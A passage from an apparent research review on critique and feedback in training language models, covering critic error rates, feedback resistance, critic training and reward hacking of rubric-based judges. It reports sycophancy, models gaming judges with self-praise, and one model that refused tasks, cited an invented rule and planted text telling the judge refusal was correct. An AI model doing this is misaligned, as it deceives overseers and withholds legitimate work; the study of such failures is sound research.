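A simple way to measure $r$ and $s$ is to tell a model that every answer is wrong. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) did this in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, using a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to predict the products of chemical reactions. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers, depending on the stage of training, compared with 3% to 6% when it was only asked to review its work. It repaired about 6% of its wrong answers. At these rates, always saying "wrong" helps only a model whose accuracy is below about 16% to 21%, and this model's accuracy was between 29% and 41%.

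The same figures give a rough limit on how often a critic can err. Suppose the critic misjudges a share $e$ of answers, and errs equally often on right and wrong ones. When it calls an answer wrong, the model repairs a share $g$ of answers that really are wrong and abandons a share $h$ of answers that are right. When it calls an answer right, the model keeps it. Then $r$ is $(1-e)g$ and $s$ is $eh$, and critique stops helping when the error rate reaches

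$$e^* = \frac{g(1-a)}{g(1-a) + h\,a}$$

For the chemistry model at 41% accuracy, $e^*$ is between 21% and 28%, so a critic that is right three times out of four might not help. If a model is equally likely to repair a wrong answer and to abandon a right one, the formula reduces to $e^* = 1 - a$, so the critic helps only if it makes mistakes less often than the model.

Training made the chemistry model more vulnerable to being told it was wrong. Compared with a neutral request to review its answer, this feedback, whether true or false, lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points after the first stage of training and by 9.2 after the last. This may be partly because the model had mostly stopped checking its own work. Before training, it used phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" in every answer. Only 11% of the examples it learned from contained such a phrase, and after training it used them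 in 13% to 15% of its answers. The larger model that wrote those examples could see the correct product, like the teachers in Kim and colleagues' experiments, though Aneesh and colleagues note that they had also asked it to be concise.

Models that do check their work can improve even with uninformative feedback. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) gave models the same verdict on every mathematics answer, whether or not it was right. Accuracy fell at first but recovered and even improved. GPT-5 mini and o4-mini gained more from a constant "incorrect" than from a constant "correct", apparently because "incorrect" made them re-examine their reasoning. The method also used a form of majority voting, which may have protected some right answers.

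### False critiques in training

One false comment can spoil a revision immediately, but a training update changes the model only slightly, and errors can cancel out over many updates. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with a model that learned to find objects in a simple grid world. Like SDPO, the method compares the probability of each action with and without a comment in the prompt. The comments indicated only whether to keep or change an action. The model still learned well when the researchers made 30% of them false.

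Some arithmetic suggests why. If a true comment moves the model one unit towards the better action and a false one moves it one unit away, the average movement is

$$(1-e) - e = 1 - 2e$$

When 30% of comments are false, the model still improves, but at 40% of full speed. It stops improving only when half the comments are false, regardless of how accurate it already is. The researchers also attribute this tolerance to a part of their method that limits how much each update can change the model.

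This protection depends on the errors being random, but a real critic is likely to repeat its mistakes. If it treats equal and opposite changes as cancelling, it will push the model the same way on every such question, and more training will make the problem worse.

*MulFeRL* shows what can happen with a weak critic. It trained Qwen3-4B by four methods, each with four critics. The table shows average first-attempt accuracy. Training on rewards alone reached 61.3%.

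| Critic | SDPO | RLTF-FM | Critique-GRPO | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.9% | 58.4% | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| Untrained copy of the model | 60.1% | 59.7% | 61.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.8% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 62.8% | 63.7% | 68.4% |

With the smallest critic, three of the four methods scored about three points lower than training on rewards alone. The critics in the table differ in how much they explain as well as in how often they are wrong, so we can't work out an error rate from it.

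MulFeRL did no worse than rewards alone even with the smallest critic, probably because it learns from a revision only when a check against the answer key shows progress. With this check, a bad critique mostly wastes an attempt. SDPO and RLTF-FM have no such check on what they learn from the critique, and Critique-GRPO can use a wrong revision when it has nothing better.

The harm done by each kind of wrong verdict also depends on whether it is used for revision or training. If the critic approves a wrong answer during revision, the model usually keeps it. But if that approval becomes a reward, training makes the wrong answer more likely. False approval seems particularly harmful for people too. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of feedback in statistics teaching, cites research in which students were harmed most by being told that a wrong answer was right, because they found this kind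 of mistake in feedback harder to detect.

### Correct critiques that models do not use

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the opposite failure, in which models ignore good critiques, by giving them nearly perfect ones. The five models tested, from Meta and Anthropic, were among the strongest available in early 2025. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini read the correct answer, along with a full solution where one was available, and explained what had gone wrong. The software masked the final answer if it appeared in the critique. The model being tested then tried again, up to ten times.

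The critiques helped a lot. On AIME problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only whether its answers were right. But every model levelled off below the accuracy the researchers estimated it would reach if it used all the feedback. Even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points short on the AIME. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to one or two options they had been told were wrong, although they could have found the answer by elimination.

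To find out whether the critiques were at fault, Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 still made after ten attempts. Depending on the test, that model attributed 63% to 100% of the errors to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. People who checked a sample of the classifications agreed with 96% of them.

The researchers call this "feedback resistance", but some of it may be inability. In one test, models had to multiply five-digit numbers under unusual rules, and none got more than 20% right. A model can accept that its third step is wrong and still be unable to correct it. The researchers found no clear link between resistance and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of steps in the problem. Different models also got stuck on different questions.

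Repetition explains part of the problem. When Jiang and colleagues generated 25 answers at each attempt and discarded those the model had already tried, accuracy improved but still fell short of the target. In small models, the failed attempt itself may encourage repetition. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that had to call software tools. After a call failed, all six became more likely to repeat it exactly if the failed call and its error message stayed in the prompt. Most of the effect came from the failed call itself. In one set of tasks, the error message slightly increased the effect, perhaps because it repeated the tool's name and the faulty input. This fits the SDPO experiment in which a teacher that could see the failed program was more likely to reproduce it.

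Models also fail to act on some comments from ordinary users. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* reports that a small model fixed 53% of the problems that users raised in real conversations when the user's comment was in its prompt, compared with 26% when it wasn't. A large model fixed 89% with the comment and 70% without it.

### Training models to use critique

Developers can train models to use critiques better. An early example is *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape* (2024), in which an automated critic pointed out errors, such as a text that was too long or ended with the wrong word. The model's reward was its best score at any point in the conversation.

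*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to mathematics. The critic can be the same model as the learner, but it also reads the reference solution. It comments after each wrong answer without revealing the right one, and the learner gets a reward of 1 if it solves the problem before the conversation ends. In a separate test of such critics, the researchers found signs in only 0.3% of cases that the critic had given away the solution.

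They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash this way and tested it, with a critic's help, on subjects outside its training.

| Test with critique | Untrained | Trained on single attempts | Trained in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces) | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Language puzzles (Linguini) | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |
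| Average | 31.9% | 31.9% | 38.9% |

The conversational training helped on all three tests, though two-thirds of the average gain comes from the language puzzles. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same kind of problem did not help on average. On a hard mathematics test, the trained model came close to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two conversations about the same equation, the untrained model repeated its first answer despite precise corrections, while the trained model tried new approaches and eventually solved it.

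The trained model also did better on tasks with no critic, beating both other versions on seven of ten multi-turn tasks, including mazes and word games. But in an experiment with a smaller model, conversational training improved first attempts at mathematics no more than ordinary training did, and its advantage appeared only as the conversation went on.

Klissarov and colleagues ask whether the same training could encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. The concern is reasonable because their critic knew the solution and commented only after wrong answers, so the learner never had to defend a right answer against a false comment. This training should raise $r$, but nothing in it keeps $s$ low. With accuracy at 0.8, raising $r$ from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the limit on $s$ only from 0.10 to 0.15, so a modest increase in $s$ could cancel the gain.

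A developer could include false comments on right answers in the training conversations and reward the model for keeping its answer. The developer would need to measure $r$ and $s$ separately to test whether this worked, because overall accuracy could rise even if both had risen.

### Rewarding critics for better revisions

The other way to improve the balance between repaired and spoiled answers is to train the critic. Tayal and colleagues note that developers usually have one model write both the answers and the critiques, although specially trained critics do better. Training a critic requires a way to score its comments, such as asking a judge which comment looks better or checking how the answer changes when a model follows the comment.

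Xie and colleagues' method, CTRL, takes the second approach. Their critic comments on a program, a separate model revises it, and the critic gets a reward of 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise. The critic writes several comments on the same program, and the update favours those that led to better results than the others. Before this reinforcement learning, the critic learns to imitate comments written with the test results in view. At the end of training, it has to comment without seeing test results.

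The next table shows the effect on difficult competition problems, of which the programming model solved 7.9% without critique. The second column gives the critic's score, out of 100, for telling working programs from faulty ones. The last two columns give $r$ and $s$, calculated from the published results.

| Critic | Judging score | Accuracy after revision | Wrong programs repaired ($r$) | Right programs spoiled ($s$) |
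|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.2 | 8.4% | 2.5% | 23% |
| After imitation | 68.6 | 8.4% | 3.8% | 38% |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 11.8% | 5.1% | 11% |

Training the critic by imitation made it better at judging programs, but its comments turned more correct programs into incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning barely changed its judging score but reduced how often this happened by more than two-thirds. The estimates of $s$ are imprecise because few programs were correct to begin with, but they agree with the agent experiments, where a critic's ability to recognise failure was also a poor predictor of whether its comments would help.

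The trained critic did better than GPT-4o, whose comments raised accuracy to 10.7%. After five rounds of the trained critic's comments, accuracy reached 16.2%. The trained critic also raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one it had trained with, from 20.6% to 23.0% on these problems. On a different set of recent programming problems, however, GPT-4o did better with comments from the untrained critic than from the trained one.

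Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, compared the two ways of scoring comments directly. In their method, RCO, a model writes $M$ revisions after reading a critique $c$, and a judge compares each revision with the original answer. The critic's reward is

$$\text{utility}(c) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j$$

where $p_j$ is 1 if the judge prefers revision $j$, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. A critique that leads to four better revisions out of five and one worse one therefore gets 0.8. In the alternative, DPCO, the same judge reads pairs of critiques and says which is better, and the critic learns to write the kind it prefers.

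Yu and colleagues then measured the accuracy of revised answers on problems with known answers or working program tests. These are the results with LLaMA-3-8B as the critic.

| Training of the critic | Competition mathematics (MATH) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 58.1% | 39.3% |
| Rewarded for critiques the judge prefers (DPCO) | 21.9% | 60.8% | 39.0% |
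| Rewarded for better revisions (RCO) | 32.3% | 71.0% | 41.1% |

Training the critic to write comments that looked good hardly helped and made competition mathematics worse. Human raters gave similar evidence on question answering, where they preferred DPCO's critiques in 40% of cases and RCO's in 32.5%. But they preferred the revisions that followed RCO's critiques in 47.5% of cases, against 37.5% for DPCO's. This comparison covered only 40 answers, so the reversal could be chance, but RCO's lead across all five kinds of task was also larger for revisions than for critiques. According to Yu and colleagues, DPCO's critiques were often more thorough but offered vaguer suggestions, and some were wrong.

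Neither experiment used the new critics to train the model that wrote the answers. Rewarding critics for better revisions may not produce the best critics for such training, because a critic can also earn the reward by putting the solution in its comment, which may teach the model little about other problems.

### What anchors the critic

RCO's reward still depends on a language model's opinion of the revisions, so a critic could learn to write comments that make answers more appealing to the judge but no more accurate. The tests with known answers suggest this was not the main effect. A developer can reduce the risk by tying the critic to something other than a model's opinion, and developers have done this at different points in the process.

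| Method | Independent check | How the developer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL | Program tests | To reward the critic |
| Klissarov and colleagues | Reference solutions or program tests | As information for the critic |
| MulFeRL | Answer key | To decide which revisions the model learns from |
| CriticGPT | Errors identified by people | To train the critic |
| RCO | None during training | A judge model compares revisions with originals |

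Letting a critic read test results can work as well as training it. When Xie and colleagues gave their untrained critic the test results, its comments raised accuracy on the competition problems to 11.8% and broke no correct programs. This matched the trained critic's result without test results. Passing the raw test results directly to the programming model raised accuracy only to 9.0%, so the critic's interpretation helped. But the critic must be able to interpret the results. In a preliminary test, a critic with seven billion parameters read the test results and still lowered the accuracy of a programming model of the same size by a third.

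People can do the checking where no test exists, as they did for CriticGPT, which OpenAI built in 2024 to find bugs in code. Yu and colleagues describe it as a critic trained with human feedback on errors that people had identified. It found bugs more reliably than critics without such training, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer of these invented bugs than it did alone. An invented bug can lead a model to rewrite code that already works, so the same rate of invented bugs does more damage when more of the code is correct.

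## Evaluative critique and learning to please the critic

Even a critic that makes few mistakes can misdirect training if the model learns only from its opinion. If the critic writes only "Clear and convincing" or "This is weak work", the model can get the better comment with a confident tone or a tidy layout as well as with correct arithmetic.

### Approval as quality plus appeal

As before, the critic's approval $r$ is the sum of the work's quality, $q$, and its appeal, $b$, which is everything else the critic responds to. How much quality rises when approval rises depends on how widely $q$ and $b$ vary among the model's answers. Let $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_b$ be their standard deviations and $\rho$ the correlation between them.

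Because a small update weights each answer by how far its approval is above average, average approval rises in proportion to the variance of $r$, and average quality changes in proportion to the covariance of $q$ and $r$. Dividing one by the other gives the change in quality for each point of approval:

$$\frac{\Delta q}{\Delta r} = \frac{\sigma_q^2 + \rho\,\sigma_q\sigma_b}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_q\sigma_b}$$

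If quality has a spread of 1, appeal has a spread of 2 and the two are independent, the ratio is $1/(1+4)$, so a fifth of the gain in approval is a gain in quality. If the correlation is −0.7, the ratio is $-0.4/2.2$, so quality falls by about 0.18 for each point that approval rises. With these spreads, quality starts to fall once the correlation drops below −0.5. But if appeal varies less than quality does, quality rises with approval whatever the correlation.

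Training can also worsen the ratio over time, because the model's answers differ less in quality as it fixes its most obvious mistakes. If $\sigma_q$ halves to 0.5 while the spread of independent appeal stays at 2, quality's share of the gain falls from 20% to about 6%. This may be one reason training on approval often improves the work at first and damages it later.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) derive essentially the same relation between a cheap judge's scores and an expert's. In their experiments, it usually predicted that the expert's scores would rise, even when they were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that problems such as incoherence or excessive length can make quality collapse suddenly, which a formula for small steps doesn't capture.

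Quality and appeal may also be negatively correlated in practice. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to sound warmer gave wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often on ordinary questions, and 11.0 points more often when the user stated a belief. If users prefer warmth, selecting for their approval could lower accuracy even though no user wants wrong answers.

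### Why specific critique leaves less room

A specific criticism such as "Step 2 takes 20% of the old price" can be checked against the answer, unlike "This is weak work", and the critic has to look at step 2 to write it. Tone and layout then have fewer ways to influence the outcome, so appeal should vary less. In the example where quality and appeal are independent, reducing the spread of appeal from 2 to 0.5 raises quality's share of the gain from a fifth to four-fifths.

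A model can still learn to please the critic, because the critic can misjudge specific points too, and its comments may cover only part of what makes an answer good. A detailed comment can also be persuasive when it is wrong. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites research in which detailed reasoning made models more likely to give way to a rebuttal, even when the rebuttal's conclusion was false. The same research found that casual feedback swayed models more than formal critique, so vague comments can do harm too.

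Whether a model learns to please its critic depends as much on the training method as on the wording of the critique. The model can learn this only if the critic's approval affects which outputs become more likely. That happens when approval is the reward, when it determines which revisions the model imitates, or when a favourable comment in the prompt influences the answers. If training uses an answer key to select revisions instead, as in MulFeRL, the model gains nothing by pleasing the critic.

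### Users' approval and sycophancy

The early evidence came from training on people's preferences. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people, and models trained to predict their preferences, sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that this kind of training made a model better at convincing people with limited time that its answers were right, but did not make the answers correct more often. In the same year, Williams and colleagues rewarded models for the approval of simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the few users who were easiest to influence and behaved normally with the others.

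In April 2025, OpenAI released and later withdrew an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, conspicuously flattering. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes that had each looked beneficial. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

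A thumbs-up is an evaluative critique without words. OpenAI also uses thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, when it tests a candidate model on a small group of users. This test has the same weakness as the reward, because a model that has learned to win approval will do well on both. Futurism reports that expert testers had raised concerns about the model's behaviour. OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

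Training on approval is probably not the only source of sycophancy, or even the main one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares models at successive stages of training and concludes that sycophancy arises mainly in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, before preference training. The evidence from pre-training is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* notes that one team found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, but a later check on OpenAI's models didn't reproduce the finding.

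These findings don't rule out an effect of approval. The same paper describes a benchmark on which models protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did, and says that preference datasets reward this behaviour. Approval may also influence the model through fine-tuning examples, since somebody chose them as good answers. But a developer who finds that a finished model flatters users can't assume that preference training caused it without measuring the flattery before and after that stage.

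### Giving a judge a known taste

In ordinary training nobody can observe $q$ and $b$ separately. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever the answer had a feature they had chosen. The feature could be certain words, a set format, phrases of blessing, or praise of the answer itself. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to follow instructions and answer health questions, rewarding one feature at a time.

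In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary judge's score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare in that kind of answer for training to reinforce it. The table shows scores on separate tests after training, with dashes for the two runs without exploitation.

| Reward in training | Instruction test | Health test |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
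| Ordinary judge | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| With a bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| With a bonus for a set format | 27.3 | – |
| With a bonus for blessings | – | 43.2 |
| With a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Every bonus that the model learned to exploit made it perform worse than training with the ordinary judge did, and self-praise hurt performance the most on both tests.

The correlation between quality and appeal also seems to affect when the model starts exploiting a critic's preference. On instruction tasks, it began exploiting the favoured words after 116 training steps and self-praise only after 478. Early in training, answers with the favoured words succeeded about as often as others, while answers containing self-praise had about half the odds of success. Rewarding quality therefore discouraged self-praise at first. A preference that conflicts with quality may take longer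 to show up in training and then do more harm, but this pattern comes from only six cases and needs testing.

Some of the damaged models scored about as well as before on a general benchmark that uses another language model to compare answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge shared some of the preferences the models had learned to satisfy.

### Learning to satisfy a checklist

Many developers now replace an overall score with a rubric, a list of specific criteria for each task. A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This is closer to task-level critique than to an overall verdict such as "This is weak work", so it should give the model less room to raise its reward just by pleasing the judge.

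Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much room remains for reward hacking. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then judged the same answers against the same criteria.

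At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three reference judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

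Stronger and weaker judges made similar mistakes. About a third of the wrongly credited criteria required two things when the answer contained only one. In about a fifth, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. Specific criteria thus limit what a judge can reward, but a judge that applies them loosely still rewards answers for resembling good ones.

A second problem appeared even with the strong judge. When the three reference models compared medical answers using the rubrics, they picked the trained model's on 85.8% of the questions, but without the rubrics they picked the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

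Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the rubrics. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should include, and only 9% was for mistakes or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways an answer might go wrong. A rubric for the price question might give credit for a worked calculation, a mention of the two bases and a final percentage. An answer could meet all three criteria and still conclude that the net change is 0%.

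Their evidence for this explanation is a correlation. Answers that met more of the "include this" criteria were longer and made more factual claims, and the number of incorrect claims rose over training. They did not test whether rewriting the rubrics would fix the problem, and they trained only one model in each setting.

### When a stronger judge is fooled too

Comparing the training judge with a better judge works only if the better one is harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the better judge wasn't harder to fool. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the better judge, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and used those smaller judges to reward other models.

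Most models trained with judges that gave a score without first reasoning eventually received the highest possible score from their own judge, while the reference judge's scores for them fell. A larger judge delayed this but didn't prevent it, and a penalty for moving too far from the original model didn't prevent it either.

When models were trained with judges that reasoned before scoring, the reference judge's scores rose along with the training judges' scores, but one model achieved this with a trick. It refused the user's request, cited an invented rule against it, and added text telling the judge that refusing was correct. The researchers found this pattern consistently in the 100 answers they inspected. The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred this model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Rewriting the reference judge's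 instructions to counter the trick did not help.

This is an extreme case of pleasing the critic, since the model got top marks for not doing the task. The scores didn't reveal this because the training judge, the reference judge and the outside benchmark all had the same weakness, though a person could see the problem at once by reading a few of the answers.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers was also a poor predictor of its value in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason agreed with the reference judge more closely than a four-billion-parameter judge that did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet the reference judge's scores fell only for the models trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

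### Renewing the critic as the model changes

If a model eventually exploits any fixed judge, the developer can stop training when this happens and improve the judge. Ye and Benton tested this approach for tasks where experts can recognise good work but have time to assess only a small part of the model's output.

They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI safety research. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, played the role of the human expert. It wrote a detailed critique of each piece of work, then gave it a score from 0 to 100. A copy of the model being trained, called the proxy, provided the rewards as a cheap substitute for the expert.

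To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments. Scores rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured what share of this gain was achieved by methods that used less expert feedback. Training on the proxy with no expert feedback achieved 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for plans, even with the expert's help in choosing when to stop. The expert's scores fell when training continued past that point.

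In the first version of their method, the expert's critiques reach the proxy through its prompt:

1. The expert critiques a sample of the model's current work.
2. A strong model reads ten of these critiques, compares them with the proxy's own judgements, and writes a rubric for the proxy. It does this several times, and the researchers keep the rubrics that agree best with the expert.
3. The model trains on the proxy's scores for 50 steps.
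4. The expert assesses 100 new pieces of work. If its scores haven't clearly fallen, training continues. If they have, the process starts again with fresh critiques.

The frequent checks matter because Ye and Benton found it hard to undo the damage once a model had learned to exploit the proxy. The checks also take a lot of expert effort. Most of the expert's assessments went into detecting exploitation and choosing between rubrics, and very few into writing rubrics.

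In the second version, the researchers fine-tune the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, and update it with new ones every few hundred steps. The next table compares the two versions. "Saving" is the number of expert assessments direct training needed divided by the number each version needed.

| How the critiques reach the proxy | Stories: share of gain | Stories: saving | Plans: share of gain | Plans: saving |
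|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics in its prompt | up to 35% | 50 times | about 35% | 30 times |
| Fine-tuning | about 80% | up to 20 times | 100% | 10 times |

With more assessments, fine-tuning achieved the full gain on stories too, but the saving fell to a factor of three. On plans, the rubrics did no better than the proxy without feedback, perhaps because Haiku 4.5 was already a fairly good judge.

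Fresh critiques seem to have taught the proxy about weaknesses that appear only during training. When Ye and Benton restarted training from the original model, the proxies from the second and third rounds each produced the full gain, but the first proxy, which had learned only from critiques of the untrained model's stories, did not.

The expert's written critiques mattered more than its scores. A proxy that learned only to predict scores received as many assessments as the most successful version, but the model began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. A proxy that learned only from the critiques did as well as one that learned from both.

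Part of this advantage might come from the format, since the proxy trained on critiques writes out its reasons before it scores and the other proxy doesn't. The experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that the content of the critiques matters too. When they trained judges to reason but never showed them the reference judge's reasoning, models exploited those judges as easily as the ones that didn't reason at all.

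This method uses the critique to improve the proxy, which passes only a number, not the critique's text, to the model being trained. The study also covers only two tasks, with one or two training runs for each method.

A more basic limitation is that the expert's score is both the training target and the measure of success. The expert for stories was instructed to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musings. A model could learn to satisfy these preferences without writing better stories, and the results would look the same as if the stories had improved. The method limits how far a model can raise the proxy's score while lowering the expert's, but it doesn't stop the model from exploiting the expert's own preferences.

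### Better stories or better-liked stories?

The same doubt applies to the creative writing results of Song and colleagues. They say only that a language model graded the LitBench stories, so the grader may have been the critic itself. GPT-4.1 mini, which did not write critiques, graded a broader benchmark called WritingBench. The table shows how much each method raised the untrained model's score on the two tests, both graded from 1 to 10.

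| Method | LitBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | +2.63 | +0.21 |
| Multi-turn | +2.21 | +0.58 |
| RLTF-SD | +4.60 | +1.00 |
| RLTF-FM | +4.20 | +0.68 |
| Feedback Descent | +4.05 | −0.41 |

All the gains are much smaller on WritingBench. Feedback Descent, which rewrites the model's prompt without changing its weights, raised the score by four points on LitBench but lowered it on WritingBench. This pattern would appear if a model had mainly learned to please one grader, or if it had learned only to write stories, because WritingBench also covers subjects such as finance, law and advertising.

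The critiques don't seem to have made the problem worse. RLTF-SD's gain on WritingBench was about 22% as large as its gain on LitBench, compared with 16% for RLTF-FM and 8% for training on rewards alone. Having the critic, an unrelated model and human readers all grade the same stories would show how much of the improvement depends on the judge.

### A request for kindness that changes the verdict

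A critic can also change its standards to please the person it is advising, even without training. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied models that save notes about users and read them in later conversations. In some conversations a user described a painful event and asked for kindness, while in others a user complained that uncritical feedback had let mistakes through. After the models had saved notes on these conversations, the researchers asked them to judge unrelated work in a new session.

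After the requests for kindness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed errors in 29% of the user's incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22% without notes. When choosing between two poems, it preferred the user's weaker one 55% of the time, up from 21%. The complaints about uncritical feedback had the opposite effect. After them, Claude Opus 4.7 reported flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without notes.

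The models changed their verdicts, though the users had asked only for a different manner. Many of the notes had turned a single request into a standing rule for evaluating the user's work. Deleting a note removes the effect, but a habit trained into the weights is harder to remove. The second result is a reason not to correct flattery in critiques used for training by simply telling the critic to be tough.

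### Does evaluative critique cause the most critic-pleasing?

No experiment described here tests the fourth prediction by comparing evaluative and task-level critique from the same critic with the same training method. Song and colleagues did replace full critiques with verdicts, but a verdict is not praise or blame, and they measured accuracy against known answers.

Liu and colleagues come closest to testing whether specific comments keep a model from learning to please the critic. They trained models with the same type of judge, with and without a rubric for each task. The rubrics made the judge agree slightly more with the reference, but models still learned to exploit the judge, so specific criteria were not enough to prevent critic-pleasing. The judge returned only a score in both cases, so the experiment did not test specific comments.

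The prediction therefore remains untested. The argument that specific comments make it harder for a model to win approval merely by appealing to the critic is sound but limited, and the proxies trained on written critiques were harder to exploit than the one trained on scores. But the results with rubrics show that a model can still have ample opportunity to do this if either the critic reads each criterion loosely or the rubric omits common faults. How reliably the critic checks each point may matter more than whether its comments are specific.

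Researchers could test how the type of critique affects a model's tendency to please its critic by training three copies of the model on the same tasks. The critic would give the first copy only overall judgements, point out only specific errors to the second, and do both for the third. The third copy is included because adding a grade to a comment cancelled the comment's benefit in Butler's experiment with pupils. Researchers would have to select revisions by the critic's approval in all three cases, because otherwise the copies would gain nothing by pleasing it. They would then measure how far the critic's approval of each copy's work exceeded the copy's accuracy on an answer key that the critic never saw.

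### Detecting and limiting critic-pleasing

Where no answer key exists, a second judge can provide a partial check. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount gives higher scores throughout, but this can't make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. Scores that diverge this way are therefore good evidence of exploitation. Scores that rise together are weaker evidence of improvement, as the model that declined its tasks showed.

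Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the check measures how much less likely the model would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the reference judges' scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept rising. With the strong judge, the gap shrank until the end of training, even though judges without rubrics preferred the untrained model. The check can detect that a model has stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, but not that the criteria are wrong.

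Developers can also make the critic harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists several ways, including combining several reward models and randomly dropping some of a rubric's criteria at each step so that the model doesn't train against a fixed list. Its own method looks for faults in the rubrics and repairs them before training starts. Such repairs address missing criteria more directly than random dropping, which can't add a penalty that the rubric never had.

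Each of these measures still relies on language models' judgement. Having people read a sample of answers is slow, but it exposed a trick that had fooled three automated judges. Developers can also test whether a detection method works before relying on it by giving a judge a known preference, as Wang and colleagues did.

### When approval is the right target

Sometimes a critic's approval is what the developer wants. If a user asks for warmer letters, warmth is part of the letters' quality and belongs in $q$ rather than $b$. Similarly, no answer key could show that a reader is wrong to enjoy a poem. For tasks like these, an evaluative comment such as "I love this one" is good evidence of success, even though it doesn't identify what to change next.

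When a model is trained to win approval, the approval has to come from the right person. A language model that grades stories only predicts what readers will like, so a story it grades highly may not please them. Readers also differ, and training on their average opinion may produce writing that few of them love. Timing matters too, since a user may like a reply today and regret it next month. When OpenAI explained its April 2025 update, it pointed to this difference between short-term feedback and how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

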